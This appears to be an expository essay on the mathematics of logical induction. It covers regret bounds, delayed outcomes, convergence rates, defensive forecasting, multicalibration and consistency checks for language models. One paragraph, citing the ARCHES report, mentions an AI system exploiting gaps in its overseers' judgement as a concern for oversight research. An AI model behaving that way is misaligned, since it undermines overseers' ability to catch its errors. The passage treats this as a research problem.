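EvOp needs a modest number of tests, but waiting for them can take a long time. For a finite pool whose experts all forecast every day and keep disagreeing with the optimal one, the number of tests grows in proportion to ln(1/p), where p is the acceptable chance of failure. If every outcome arrives 99 rounds late and the experts always disagree, 20 tests take about 2,000 rounds, compared with about 10^19 rounds in the coin example.

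Let g(n) be the latest day on which the nth outcome can arrive, and let h(n) be a day by which the experts are sure to have disagreed again after day n. Each test can require applying g and then h to the previous date, so the bound comes from repeating this once per test. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor write that calling such bounds weak "is an understatement". If some outcomes never arrive, as with programs that run forever, g is infinite and the theorem gives no bound.

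### Provability induction and locked capital

Logical inductors face the same delay, because a trader cannot safely place more bets until it can determine which of its earlier ones have paid off. The clearest case is provability induction, Garrabrant and colleagues' name for the earlier result that, when theorems can be listed efficiently, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1.

The proof uses a trader that buys the day's sentence whenever it is too cheap. With a discount of 10 cents, the trader tries to buy a full share at 90 cents or less, nothing at 95 cents or more, and a proportional fraction in between, so that its orders vary continuously with the price. To limit its risk, it never holds more than one unsettled share in total. If it already holds 0.4 of a share not yet settled by the deductive process, it multiplies its next order by 0.6.

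The trader must also run in polynomial time, which may not be enough time to check whether the process has settled a sentence. On day n it therefore runs each check for only n steps and treats a share as unsettled until some check finishes. This can keep its money tied up for even longer than the proof takes.

Suppose the deductive process settles the sentence of day n on day 2ⁿ, the trader detects this immediately, and the price is 90 cents whenever the trader is free to buy. The trader buys its first share on day 1 and its second on day 2, when the first pays out. It then buys on days 4, 16 and 65,536, and next on day 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits.

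Suppose this trader is number 10 on LIA's list and has a budget of $2, which is more than it needs. Its gain is limited to 3 × 2^12 = 12,288 dollars, so at 10 cents per share it can make up to 122,880 such trades. LIA admits the trader on day 10, so the first three trades don't count. The sixth trade is already on day 2^65,536, so we can infer almost nothing from the limit on the number of trades about when the prices will be good.

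The limit also does not apply to every mispriced sentence. While the trader waits from day 16 to day 65,536, the market could price each of the 65,519 sentences in between at 90 cents, and the trader would gain nothing from them. The bound on this trader's profit therefore does not limit how many days can have large errors, as a bounded total loss does when outcomes arrive immediately.

Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose this trader for ease of proof and that a cleverer one could profit faster, such as one that buys a thousandth of a share at a time and holds a thousand such purchases at once. But by day n the process has settled only about log₂ n sentences, which is about 20 by day one million, so even this trader can have made at most about 1,020 purchases by then. A trader could also recover its money before the proof arrives by reselling a share whose price has risen, but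 not if the price stays low until then.

### What a logical inductor still learns

Provability induction holds however slow the proofs are, as long as every proof eventually arrives. If the price of the day's sentence were 90 cents or less on infinitely many days, the trader could always buy another share that cheaply after its previous one paid out. It would exploit the market by making infinitely many profitable trades without ever risking more than $1. The same argument works for any discount, so the price must approach $1.

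Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but this general rule cannot be proved from the axioms. Each case can still be proved by running the program on that input. For large enough n, a logical inductor gives a probability near 1 to "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" by day n, even if the program will not finish on that input until day 2ⁿ. Its probabilities for the three outputs also add up to nearly 1 by then, although it may still divide that probability among them.

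Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof. After enough of Ramanujan's claims had turned out true, Hardy could reasonably believe new ones before checking them.

An efficient program that lists theorems can skip ahead and give only theorems 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, so the price of theorem n² on day n also approaches $1, just as the price of the nth theorem does. For any tolerance, once n is large enough, the price of the nth theorem stays within that tolerance of $1 from day n onwards.

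Logical inductors can also handle the repeated coins. In a version without randomness, Garrabrant and colleagues use blocks of 1, 10, 100 and more sentences, with each block repeating the claim that one extremely distant digit of π is even. If no efficient method can predict the digits, 50% is the right probability for each sentence. A forecaster that assigns 50% may still look badly calibrated after a large block of true sentences, because most of the sentences so far are then true.

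The 2016 paper could not fully treat such cases because it lacked a satisfactory definition of sequences that look random to efficient experts. *Logical Induction* supplies one, using rules that choose which sentences to count. A rule is patient if, for some function f, the total weight it gives to sentences between days n and f(n) never exceeds a fixed constant. For example, if f(n) is 10n and the days are divided into successive blocks from n to 10n, a rule that counts one sentence per block is patient, but a rule that counts every sentence is not. The definition considers every patient rule that an efficient program can compute from the market prices. If half the sentences are true in the long run under each of these rules, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 50 cents.

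Three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the 2016 paper. The institute's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* presented delayed feedback as one part of logical uncertainty and inductive coherence, which concerns logical relationships between sentences, as the other. Logical inductors also satisfy inductive coherence, so a single criterion covers both parts.

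A weaker guarantee holds for sequences that do not look random in this sense. If an efficient rule chooses sentences far enough apart for a polynomial-time program to work out each answer before the next forecast, the average difference between the prices and the truth values approaches zero on the chosen sentences. EvOp uses the same spacing for its tests, and when the delays grow exponentially, so do the gaps between the chosen sentences.

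## What the methods share, and the regret bound that carries over

The table below compares the main pooling methods. In the limits, w is a member's starting weight, and the weights in a pool add up to at most 1.

| Method | Pool | Each member submits | Outcomes arrive | What has a limit | Limit | Computable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights, convex loss between 0 and 1 | N experts | A forecast every round | Before the next round | Regret to each expert | √((T/2) ln N) | If the experts are |
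| Exponential weights, log or squared loss | Finite or infinite list of experts | A forecast every round | Before the next round | Regret to each expert | ln(1/w) in log loss, 2 ln(1/w) in squared loss | If the experts are |
| Solomonoff's mixture | All lower semicomputable predictors | A probability for every string | Before the next bit | Log-loss regret to each predictor | ln(1/w), with w = 2^(−K(ν)) | No |
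| Kelly market | Bettors | A belief about each outcome | Before the next round | Growth of each bettor's wealth | A factor of 1/w, so log-loss regret of ln(1/w) | If the bettors are |
| EvOp | List of experts | A forecast, or nothing | After any delay | No total, but forecasts approach an optimal expert's | None | If the experts are |
| LIA | Efficient traders at every whole-dollar budget | Orders that depend on the prices | After any delay, or never | Each trader's gain in every plausible world | 3/w dollars, with w = 2^(−k−b) | Yes |

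Only the limit for general convex losses grows with the number of rounds T. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret* (2015) gives an explicit lower bound on that growth for finite numbers of rounds and experts.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi allow an expert to be a black box with unknown computing power and private information, because the learner needs only its forecasts. But LIA has to run every trader's program itself.

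### A total that cannot grow much

All these methods except EvOp rely on the same argument. Each member starts with a fixed share of some total, and the method keeps that total from growing much, so no member's share can become much larger than the original total.

For exponential weights, the total is

Q = Σ wᵢ exp(η(L − Lᵢ))

where L is the learner's total loss so far and Lᵢ is expert i's. If the weights add up to 1, Q starts at 1, because nobody has lost anything yet. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* derives its regret bound by choosing forecasts that never let a total of this kind rise. Each term then stays at or below 1, so the regret to expert i is at most (1/η) ln(1/wᵢ).

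In a Kelly market, the terms are the bettors' wealths, and in Solomonoff's mixture they are the predictors' weights after Bayesian updating. For general convex losses, Q can grow by a factor of exp(η²/8) each round, which is why T appears in the bound. In LIA, the total is the trading firm's net worth. Some of its terms can be negative, but the traders' budgets limit these losses.

A learner can keep such a total from rising even without a formula for the right forecast. *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (2007) gives the general result, which it credits to Levin and Takemura. If the total depends continuously on the forecast p, and its expected change is zero or negative when the outcome is 1 with probability p, then some forecast keeps the total from rising whichever outcome occurs.

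To see why, consider forecasts of 0 and 1. The total cannot rise if the outcome matches the forecast. If one of these forecasts is also safe under the other outcome, the learner can use it. Otherwise, outcome 1 gives the larger change when p is 0, and outcome 0 gives the larger change when p is 1. By continuity, the two changes are equal for some p in between. Their average is zero or negative, so neither is positive. LIA's MarketMaker needs Brouwer's theorem because it sets prices for many sentences at once.

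### Turning a forecaster into a trader

When answers arrive promptly, LIA's limit on traders' profits can be converted into a limit on regret like those of the older methods. Suppose there is one question a day, the deductive process publishes the answer before the next day's trading, and traders can read it. Let p be the market price, q an efficient forecaster's probability, and y the answer, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

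The forecaster's trader starts with $1. Each day, it buys

wealth × (q − p)

shares, or sells shares if this number is negative. Each share gains y − p, so the day's trading multiplies the trader's wealth by

1 + (q − p)(y − p)

If the price is 0.5 and the forecast is 0.8, a trader with $1 buys 0.3 shares for 15 cents. It ends with $1.15 if the answer is yes and $0.85 if it is no. A Kelly bettor would buy 1.2 shares and end with $1.60 or $0.40. LIA's traders cannot generally place Kelly orders, because the number of shares can grow without limit as the price approaches 0 or 1. The smaller order avoids this problem, and it always leaves the trader with at least three quarters of its wealth, even in the worst case, when the price is 0.5 and the forecast is certain and wrong.

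The trader's wealth also keeps track of the forecaster's advantage over the market in squared loss:

1 + (q − p)(y − p) ≥ exp(½[(p − y)² − (q − y)²])

This follows from the exp-concavity of squared loss. As a function of the forecast x, exp(−½(x − y)²) is concave between 0 and 1, so its graph lies on or below the tangent at x = p. At x = q, the height of that tangent is exp(−½(p − y)²) times the wealth factor. Dividing by exp(−½(p − y)²) gives the inequality. For a price of 0.5 and a forecast of 0.8, the numbers are:

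| Answer | Wealth factor | Price's squared loss | Forecaster's squared loss | exp(½ × difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1.15 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 1.11 |
| No | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Multiplying the factors for all days gives

market's regret to the forecaster ≤ 2 ln(trader's wealth)

For example, in the three rounds at the beginning of this account, the learner's forecasts of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6 can serve as prices and expert A as the forecaster. The trader's wealth is multiplied by 1.06, 0.97 and 1.08, so it grows from $1 to $1.11. The inequality limits the regret to 0.21, and the actual regret is 0.13.

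If the market's regret to an efficient forecaster were unbounded, this trader's wealth would be unbounded too. Its wealth stays above zero, so it could never lose more than its initial dollar, and it would therefore exploit the market. The trader is efficient because its order for day n is a continuous formula whose length is polynomial in n. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, so every logical inductor has bounded squared-loss regret to every efficient forecaster when answers arrive promptly. A forecaster can abstain by setting q equal to p, so the result also covers specialists.

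### The bound for LIA

For LIA, the conversion gives an explicit number. The trader needs a budget of only $1. If it is number k on the list of traders, its gain is less than 3 × 2^(k+1) dollars, so

regret < 2 ln(1 + 3 × 2^(k+1))

The trader's starting weight is w = 2^(−k−1), so the bound is 2 ln(1 + 3/w), or about 31 for k = 20. With the same starting weight, the bound for exponential weights is 2 ln(1/w), or about 29. LIA's limit on gains has no logarithm, but this bound does because the trader reinvests its winnings, so a steady advantage in forecasting makes its wealth grow exponentially.

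This bound counts only days on which LIA carries out the trader's orders. LIA ignores trader k before day k, so the trader must not start its accounts earlier. If its accounts already showed that its $1 had grown to $1,000, its first real order could put far more than $1 at risk. If the list is quick to generate, the trader's program can generate the first n entries on each day n and start trading once its own entry appears. The market's regret can grow by at most 1 on each day before day k, so for k = 20 the limit on regret from day 1 onwards is about 50.

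A program of realistic length would be much further down the list. If it were number one million, the bound would be about 1.4 million, plus up to another million for the days before it joined. Weighting traders in proportion to 1/(k(k + 1)) instead of 2^(−k) would reduce the 1.4 million to 59, but the program would still join just as late.

An order based on the same inequality as Vovk's rule would bring the factor of 2 down close to ½, and the limit for k = 20 would be about 8. Such an order contains exponentials, which traders can only approximate by polynomials.

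No single number bounds the regret of every logical inductor. If we change a logical inductor's prices on the first million days, the result is still a logical inductor, but its regret may be higher by as much as a million. Log loss would be even less suitable, because a single price of zero for a true sentence makes it infinite.

This regret bound follows from the lemmas Garrabrant and colleagues use to prove that LIA works, but they do not state it, and it appears to be unpublished for logical inductors. Their closest argument uses a trader that stakes a small fixed fraction of its wealth on each chosen sentence and sells when the next one comes up. They compare this trader to a Kelly bettor and use the logarithm of its wealth to prove that the prices have no lasting bias.

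Similar results exist for prediction with expert advice. The trader's expected gain is zero if the answer is yes with probability p, so the weighted total wealth of many such traders meets the conditions of the defensive forecasting lemma. A forecaster can therefore keep that total from rising and so limit its own regret to 2 ln(1/w). *Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice* (Chernov, Kalnishkan and colleagues, 2010) shows that defensive forecasting gives the same guarantees as Vovk's method, and even the same predictions.

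### Reading yesterday's answer

The trader needs yesterday's answer to calculate its wealth. But in the original definition, traders receive the date and the prices and not the published sentences, so they must compute past answers themselves.

This makes the result less interesting than it first appears, because a program that can find the answer to day n's question in polynomial time on day n + 1 can also find it in polynomial time on day n. An efficient forecaster can therefore be right every time, with zero loss, and the regret bound becomes a limit on the market's total squared error. For example, if the question on day n is whether n is prime, and the perfect forecaster's trader is number 20, LIA's squared errors from day 20 onwards add up to less than 32.

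Under the original definition, regret is also bounded when the questions come on days 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, where each date is 2 to the power of the one before. By each of these days, an efficient trader has time to run a computation whose number of steps is exponential in the previous date. It can therefore know the previous answer even if no efficient forecaster could have worked it out at the time.

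A small change to the definition covers daily questions that nobody can answer in advance, such as coin tosses. Each trader's program takes the sentences published up to the previous day as an extra input, which TradingFirm supplies, and the rest of the proof stays the same. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest applications of this kind, such as a market that learns to predict the bits of a webcam image. With the change, a forecaster such as Laplace's rule can use the published bits, and LIA's regret to it is bounded whatever the source of the bits.

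### When bets stay unsettled

The conversion fails if too many bets are unsettled at once. If the price is always 0.5, the forecast is always 0.8 and no answers arrive, a trader that calculates its wealth only from settled bets spends 15 cents every day. After ten days it has spent $1.50, and it would lose all of it if all ten sentences were false, which is still plausible. Its loss in the worst plausible world grows by 15 cents a day. If LIA gave it a budget of $1, Budgeter would reduce its seventh order and block all the later ones.

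A trader can have this problem even if it always makes money. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader buys 10 shares of a sentence over several days and then sells them all at a profit. It does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000 and so on. This trader does not exploit the market, because the amount it could lose before selling grows without limit.

If the delay has a fixed limit, the trader can divide its money among accounts. Suppose every answer is delayed by 99 days. The trader can open 100 accounts with 1 cent each and use them in turn, so each account has at most one unsettled bet. The limit on the trader's total wealth also limits the average growth factor of the accounts. The average logarithm of these factors is at most the logarithm of their average, so the regret bound is 100 times as large, or about 3,100 for k = 20.

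No such method works when delays grow without limit, because regret can then be unbounded. In the earlier example with blocks of sentences about distant digits of π, a logical inductor's prices approach 50 cents, as they should, but its regret relative to a forecaster that always gives a probability of 1 keeps reaching new highs as longer blocks turn out true. To keep its regret bounded, the market would have to follow this lucky forecaster.

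A trader that skips most questions, like the one in the proof of provability induction, can stay within its budget, but its wealth does not reflect the market's losses on the questions it skipped.

### Forecasters that respond to the price

In prediction with expert advice, experts usually announce their forecasts before the learner does. In logical induction, a trader's order depends on the price, so the forecaster behind it can be a rule such as "5 points above the market". Chernov and colleagues call such forecasters second-guessing experts in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, and prove that the usual guarantees extend to them as long as they respond continuously to the learner's forecast.

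The conversion also works for these forecasters, and it turns the regret bound into a limit on bias. Suppose a rule adds 0.05 to every price between 70 and 80 cents and otherwise abstains, with the adjustment fading out continuously at the edges of the range. On a day with the full adjustment, the rule's advantage over the market in squared loss is

0.1 × (y − p) − 0.0025

If the full adjustment applies on 10,000 days and the regret bound is 31, the differences y − p on those days add up to at most 560, so the proportion of true sentences can exceed the average price by at most 5.6 percentage points. A rule that subtracts 0.05 gives a similar limit in the other direction. Smaller adjustments give tighter limits over longer periods.

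A small pool of ordinary experts does not guarantee good calibration. In a well-calibrated market, about 80% of the events given a probability of 0.8 happen. The Kelly market whose price approached 0.8 for an event with a probability of 0.6 was badly calibrated, even though it satisfied its regret bound.

When answers arrive slowly, logical inductors have a weaker guarantee, which Garrabrant and colleagues call recurring unbiasedness. The guarantee applies when an efficient rule, which may depend on the prices, selects sentences that the axioms eventually settle. The average difference between price and truth value on those sentences comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again, and if it converges, it converges to zero. In the blocks about digits of π, for example, the average difference is small only when the proportion of true sentences crosses 50%.

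The choice of subsequences matters because overall calibration is easy to fake. A forecaster whose 80% predictions come true only 70% of the time can improve its record by also giving 80% to claims it knows are true. An efficient rule that picks out these known truths would reveal the bias.

### Relationships between sentences

Regret compares forecasts with outcomes one question at a time, so it does not measure whether forecasts for different questions are consistent with each other. Suppose that each day brings seven new sentences, exactly three of which are true, and that it is hard to tell which three. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, once enough days have passed, a logical inductor's prices for the seven sentences add up to nearly 3 on the day they appear, though each price may still be far from the sentence's truth value. This theorem, affine coherence, covers every linear inequality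 between truth values that an efficient program can write down each day. For example, if one program printing an error message always implies that another program outputs 0, the price of the claim that the second program outputs 0 will eventually be at least about as high as the price of the claim that the first prints an error message.

Traders can enforce such relationships even between sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. These sentences have no outcome, and therefore no loss or regret. If the axioms prove that two such sentences cannot both be true, the price of "one or the other" still approaches the sum of their prices.

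Logical inductors also develop consistent expectations about their own future prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the day-n price of the nth sentence approaches the market's day-n expectation of that sentence's price at a chosen later date. If the expected price next year is 90 cents, today's price should already be close to 90 cents. Regret bounds do not require this, because they compare each forecast only with the outcome.

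## Why logical induction has no convergence rate

When answers arrive promptly, a logical inductor has bounded regret relative to every efficient forecaster, but no theorem gives a day by which its prices will be good. Some of the obstacles come from how Garrabrant and colleagues set up the theory, and a different definition or algorithm could remove them. Another applies to any program that tries to recognise theorems.

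### What the criterion permits on a given day

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. The proof has to deal with traders that keep using early prices. Suppose that every day a trader buys a number of shares equal to the day-1 price of some sentence. If we change that price from 0.40 to zero, the trader stops trading, even though all later prices are the same. A second trader can avoid this by storing 0.40 and using it instead of the new price. Once the changed days are over, it makes the same trades at the same prices as the first trader in the original market. Their total gains therefore differ by at most a fixed amount, so if one trader exploits its market, the other does too.

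So any finite record of prices could be the beginning of a logical inductor. For example, we could overwrite the first million days of LIA's prices, pricing "1 + 1 = 2" at zero on each of those days, and the result would still be a logical inductor. Therefore, no theorem that holds for all logical inductors can guarantee anything about the price on a particular day. It is also impossible to tell from finitely many days of prices whether a market is a logical inductor.

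This limitation comes from the definition, and a particular algorithm can do better. Under LIA, trader k with a budget of b dollars always gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. Suppose that trader 10 buys one share of "1 + 1 = 2" every day, and that the deductive process has published the sentence by day 10. The trader then needs a budget of only $1, so it gains less than $6,144. LIA therefore prices the sentence at zero on fewer than 6,144 days from day 10 onwards. A stricter definition could include a limit of this kind, and overwriting a million days of prices would then violate the definition. The limit would still not determine when the bad days occur.

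### No program can compute a rate for all theorems

A convergence rate for theorems would be a function that takes a sentence φ and a tolerance ε and returns a day. If φ is provable, its price must stay above 1 − ε after that day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no logical inductor has a computable function of this kind, provided its axioms are strong enough to describe computations.

Suppose that a program could compute f. To find out whether φ is provable, we could run two searches in parallel:

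- The first looks for a proof of φ. If it finds one, φ is provable.
- The second looks for a whole number b and a day n later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is 1 − 1/b or less. If it finds them, φ is unprovable.

If φ is provable, the first search succeeds, and the second never does, because the price stays above 1 − 1/b after day f(φ, 1/b). If φ is unprovable, the first search fails, but the second succeeds, because logical inductors are non-dogmatic and the limiting price of φ is therefore below 1. For example, if the limit is 0.97, then when b is 50 the second search looks for a price of 0.98 or less after day f(φ, 1/50), and it eventually finds one. The two searches would therefore determine whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do.

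The second search has to try smaller and smaller tolerances, because the limiting price of an unprovable sentence might be 0.9997. But no computable rate exists even for a single tolerance, such as 0.01. Let φ be the claim that program i outputs 1. Peano arithmetic proves φ if the program outputs 1 and proves not-φ if it outputs 0. With a computable rate, we could wait until φ and not-φ must each cost more than 99 cents if provable. We could then wait for a day when the two prices add up to less than $1.10, which must happen because the limiting prices add up to $1. On that day, if either sentence is provable, it costs more than 99 cents and the other costs less than 11 cents. Choosing the more expensive sentence for every i would therefore give one of the separating sequences described earlier, which no algorithm can produce.

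The same argument applies to provability induction, the result that the day-n price of the nth theorem on an efficiently computable list approaches $1 as n grows. A list may repeat one theorem every day, so a computable rate covering all such lists would also cover every individual theorem.

This problem also arises without markets. A program that gives every sentence a probability of ½ until it finds a proof or a refutation eventually gets every theorem right. It has no computable rate either, because a computable upper bound on its waiting time would again decide which sentences are provable. Svozil describes a related limit for programs that eventually stop. The longest running time among such programs of a given length grows so fast with length that no program can calculate it.

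Solomonoff's mixture M has no computable convergence rate either, but its total expected error has an explicit bound for every computable source. A logical inductor has a comparable bound only when answers arrive promptly, because slow proofs keep its traders' capital tied up in unsettled bets.

### Rates for narrower classes of sentences

The impossibility proof does not apply to a class of sentences whose proofs have a known maximum length, because we can find out which of them are provable by checking every proof up to that length. A small change to LIA gives a rate for such a class. MarketMaker can price every published sentence at exactly $1 and search for the other prices as before. A published sentence is true in every plausible world, so nobody gains or loses by trading it at $1, and the proof that LIA works still holds. Suppose the deductive process publishes every theorem with a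 proof of up to n characters by day n. A sentence with a proof of at most 5,000 characters then has a price of $1 from day 5,000 onwards. The original LIA limits only the total error after publication, so a large error can still occur at any time.

A rate that begins when the proof appears is not very useful, since by then anyone can read the answer. Logical induction is attractive because its prices can be right much earlier. For example, given one list of theorems with known proof lengths, we might want to know a day after which the price of the nth theorem on day n is always above 99 cents. The impossibility proof doesn't rule this out, but the existing proof of provability induction doesn't provide such a day, because it shows only that a trader would make infinitely many profitable trades if the prices stayed too low.

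Restricting the class of patterns does not necessarily give a date by which learning will be complete. In E. Mark Gold's model of learning, a learner receives a growing sequence of bits and must eventually settle on one program that generates it, without having to detect when it has succeeded. Svozil notes that no algorithm can do this for all computable sequences, but that it is possible for some restricted classes, such as the sequences that primitive recursive functions generate. These functions use only loops whose length is fixed before they begin, so they always finish. A learner can list them and keep the first one that fits the data so far. If the right function is number 1,000 on the list, the learner switches functions at most 999 times, but the last switch may still come on day one million or later.

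### How long LIA takes to run

Even if we knew a convergence rate in days, we would not know how much computation LIA needs. Garrabrant and colleagues describe LIA's running time as underspecified, because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and possible prices.

TradingFirm pairs every program with a polynomial time limit, and the order of these pairs can greatly affect its running time. Suppose the second pair allows n^100 steps on day n and its program never finishes. TradingFirm must then run it for 2^100 (about 10^30) steps on day 2. If this pair is number 1,000 on the list, TradingFirm doesn't run it until day 1,000. But if the program contains a useful trader, the market can't benefit from it until then either.

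MarketMaker's brute-force search for prices is also slow. If the firm trades 20 sentences and MarketMaker tries only whole-cent prices, there are about 10^40 combinations, and MarketMaker may need to check each one against a million assignments of true and false. Whole-cent prices also soon become too coarse, because the permitted gain on day n is 2^(−n) dollars, which is less than a ten-thousandth of a cent by day 20.

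Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long each day's prices take to compute and how many days the prices take to converge, but they leave its size as an open problem. To see that some trade-off exists, suppose we keep only a logical inductor's prices from days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and renumber these as days 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, along with the published sentences. The result is still a logical inductor, because any trader that exploited it could exploit the original market by trading only on the days we kept. If the price of a sentence settled by day one million in the original market, it settles by day 21 in the new one. But computing the prices for day 21 takes as long as computing those for day 1,048,576 did before. A useful convergence rate would therefore have to count computing steps as well as days.

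### Logical induction as an ideal

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, objected that the theory does not estimate how much computation a reasoner needs for particular tasks. It also sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited resources can do. Their report examines how AI research might reduce the risk of human extinction, and several of its proposals depend on such estimates. For example, people overseeing an AI system must be able to notice when it exploits gaps in their judgement. Checking this in advance would require a lower limit on the overseers' abilities and an upper limit on the system's.

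Closure under finite changes shows that the complaint is right about upper limits. We can overwrite a million days of prices with perfect ones, as we can with bad ones, by storing the correct answer to every question that the axioms settle and that the market prices on those days. The result is still a logical inductor. The criterion is a minimum standard for the long run, so it cannot show that a task is too hard for a reasoner at a given time. The impossibility proof rules out an estimate of computation that covers all theorems, but not estimates for the specific tasks that Critch and Krueger had in mind.

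Andrew Critch also co-wrote *Logical Induction*, which had already conceded that the algorithm has "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds". The paper argues that an impractical algorithm can still serve as an ideal. Designers of practical systems will use approximations, and Garrabrant and colleagues think these will be easier to make reliable if designers can relate them to a method known to behave well in principle. They compare this with machine-learning methods that approximate Bayesian inference. They also point out that Solomonoff's mixture is uncomputable, but practical methods that combine many predictors and penalise complexity often work well.

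This defence of the theory is reasonable, but it does not answer the complaint. Exact Bayesian inference is feasible for small problems, so people can measure how far an approximation departs from it. LIA's prices take too much computation to calculate even for small problems, and other logical inductors may have quite different prices on the same day. The ideal therefore provides properties to aim for, such as consistency between related sentences, but no way to measure how close a practical method has come to it after a given amount of computation.

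### Forecasters that face a limited family of tests

Some recent forecasting methods do have explicit rates. They aim for outcome indistinguishability, a standard that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2021. A forecaster meets it if no test in a chosen family can distinguish the real outcomes from random outcomes drawn with the forecast probabilities. For yes-or-no questions, a test amounts to a rule that gives each round a weight h, which may depend on the forecast p. The forecaster passes if the total of h × (y − p) over all rounds stays small, where y is the outcome. A trader that buys h shares at price p in each round gains exactly this total, so each test is equivalent to a trader.

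Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, describe a method whose average error on such tests shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. In a simple version there are m tests, with weights that lie between −1 and 1 and depend continuously on the forecast. Let Sⱼ be the running total for test j. In each round, the sum of the squares of these totals changes by

2(y − p) × Σ Sⱼhⱼ(p) + (y − p)² × Σ hⱼ(p)²

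The second term is at most m. The first depends continuously on p, and its expected value is zero if the outcome is 1 with probability p. By the defensive forecasting result described earlier, some forecast therefore keeps the first term at or below zero whatever the outcome. After T rounds the squares of the totals add up to at most mT, so no total can exceed √(mT).

With 25 tests, every test's average error is therefore at most 0.01 after 250,000 rounds, and anyone can calculate this number of rounds in advance. The forecaster can also find a suitable p quickly by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1. This takes about 20 steps for an accuracy of one in a million, and Perdomo and Recht note that an approximate solution preserves the rate. LIA's MarketMaker cannot simply halve an interval because it must set many prices at once.

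Perdomo and Recht also turn these guarantees into regret bounds. Suppose someone uses the forecasts to decide each day whether to carry an umbrella, always choosing the action with the lower expected loss. One set of tests compares the expected and actual losses of these choices, and another does the same for always carrying an umbrella. If the differences in both sets are small on average, the person's actual average loss can be only slightly higher than that of always carrying an umbrella.

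### Multicalibration

Calibration is a more demanding goal because each of its tests counts only the rounds with one exact forecast, so the tests do not depend continuously on p. One measures calibration error by totalling p − y over the rounds that share each forecast, then adding the absolute values of these totals. Multicalibration also requires this error to be small within each of several groups of rounds. If a forecaster gives a 0.7 chance of rain on ten days and it rains on seven of them, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated overall. But if four of those days fall on weekends and it rains on all four, the forecasts are too low by a total of 1.2 on weekends and too high by 1.2 on weekdays.

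According to *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026), existing algorithms keep the multicalibration error over T rounds to about

T^(2/3) × √(log |G|)

where |G| is the number of groups, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. The exponent comes from balancing two kinds of error. Suppose a forecaster knows the true probabilities and rounds them to multiples of 1/m. Rounding contributes an error of up to T/m in total. If the forecaster uses each of the m values about T/m times, chance alone contributes about √(T/m) for each value, or √(mT) altogether. For a million rounds the best choice is m = 100, which makes both errors about 10,000, or 0.01 per round. Reducing the average to 0.001 would take about a billion rounds.

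The 2026 paper proves that no algorithm can improve on the exponent of ⅔, even with only three groups. In its example, the forecaster is told the true probability in every round. The groups contain the rounds in which its forecast is well above, well below or close to that probability. If the forecaster reports the true probabilities, random errors build up in the third group. If it shifts its forecasts to cancel these errors, it adds error in one of the other two. Ordinary calibration has no groups, so such cancellation helps, and another algorithm achieves an exponent slightly below ⅔. The best possible exponent for ordinary calibration is unknown, but it is at least 0.54389.

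The number of tests has little effect on the bound. There are about two million programs of up to 20 bits, and including a group for each would multiply the bound by only about 4. The number of tests can also grow as a power of T with little effect on the rate, so longer programs could join over time, as traders do in LIA. The forecaster would have to stop each program after a fixed number of steps, as TradingFirm does.

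A more important difference is that these methods learn every outcome before the next round. LIA also has explicit bounds on regret and bias when answers arrive that promptly. None of the multicalibration or indistinguishability bounds applies to a question whose answer arrives on day 2ⁿ. These bounds also give dates by which the average error over many rounds is small, so a single late forecast can still be far off.

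Most of this work concerns one yes-or-no question at a time. *Defensive Generation* (2026) extends Perdomo and Recht's approach to outcomes with many dimensions. This is closer to the task of a logical inductor, which must price many related sentences together.

### Traders that can hold only a few sentences

Another way to make the problem manageable is to limit how many sentences a trader can combine. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) does this for language models and cites logical induction as a forerunner. A trader may bet on at most k related claims, buying or selling one share in total, and its score is the profit it is guaranteed in every possible world. In the earlier example, with a claim priced at 0.5 and its negation at 0.3, buying half a share of each guarantees a profit of 0.10. That profit equals the largest change needed in any one probability to make them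 consistent, here by raising them to 0.6 and 0.4.

For a fixed k, a program can check all such bets in polynomial time. A thousand claims contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Checking whether all thousand probabilities are consistent with one another is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

In Dragonevskiy's experiments, bets on negations or on differently formatted versions of the same question earned guaranteed profits of up to 0.15 per share. Training a model against such bets cut the profit from negations about 100-fold, but half of the training runs ended with uninformative probabilities. Adding a penalty for poor calibration fixed this without reducing the model's accuracy on its tasks.

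These traders can detect an inconsistency immediately because they don't need to wait for any outcome, but the guarantee is weaker. A model could give a probability of 0.6 to every claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, and 0.4 to every negation. No trader could guarantee a profit from any of these pairs, so the model would pass the test forever. A logical inductor would eventually correct the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9, because its traders can also profit from patterns that emerge only over many settled bets.
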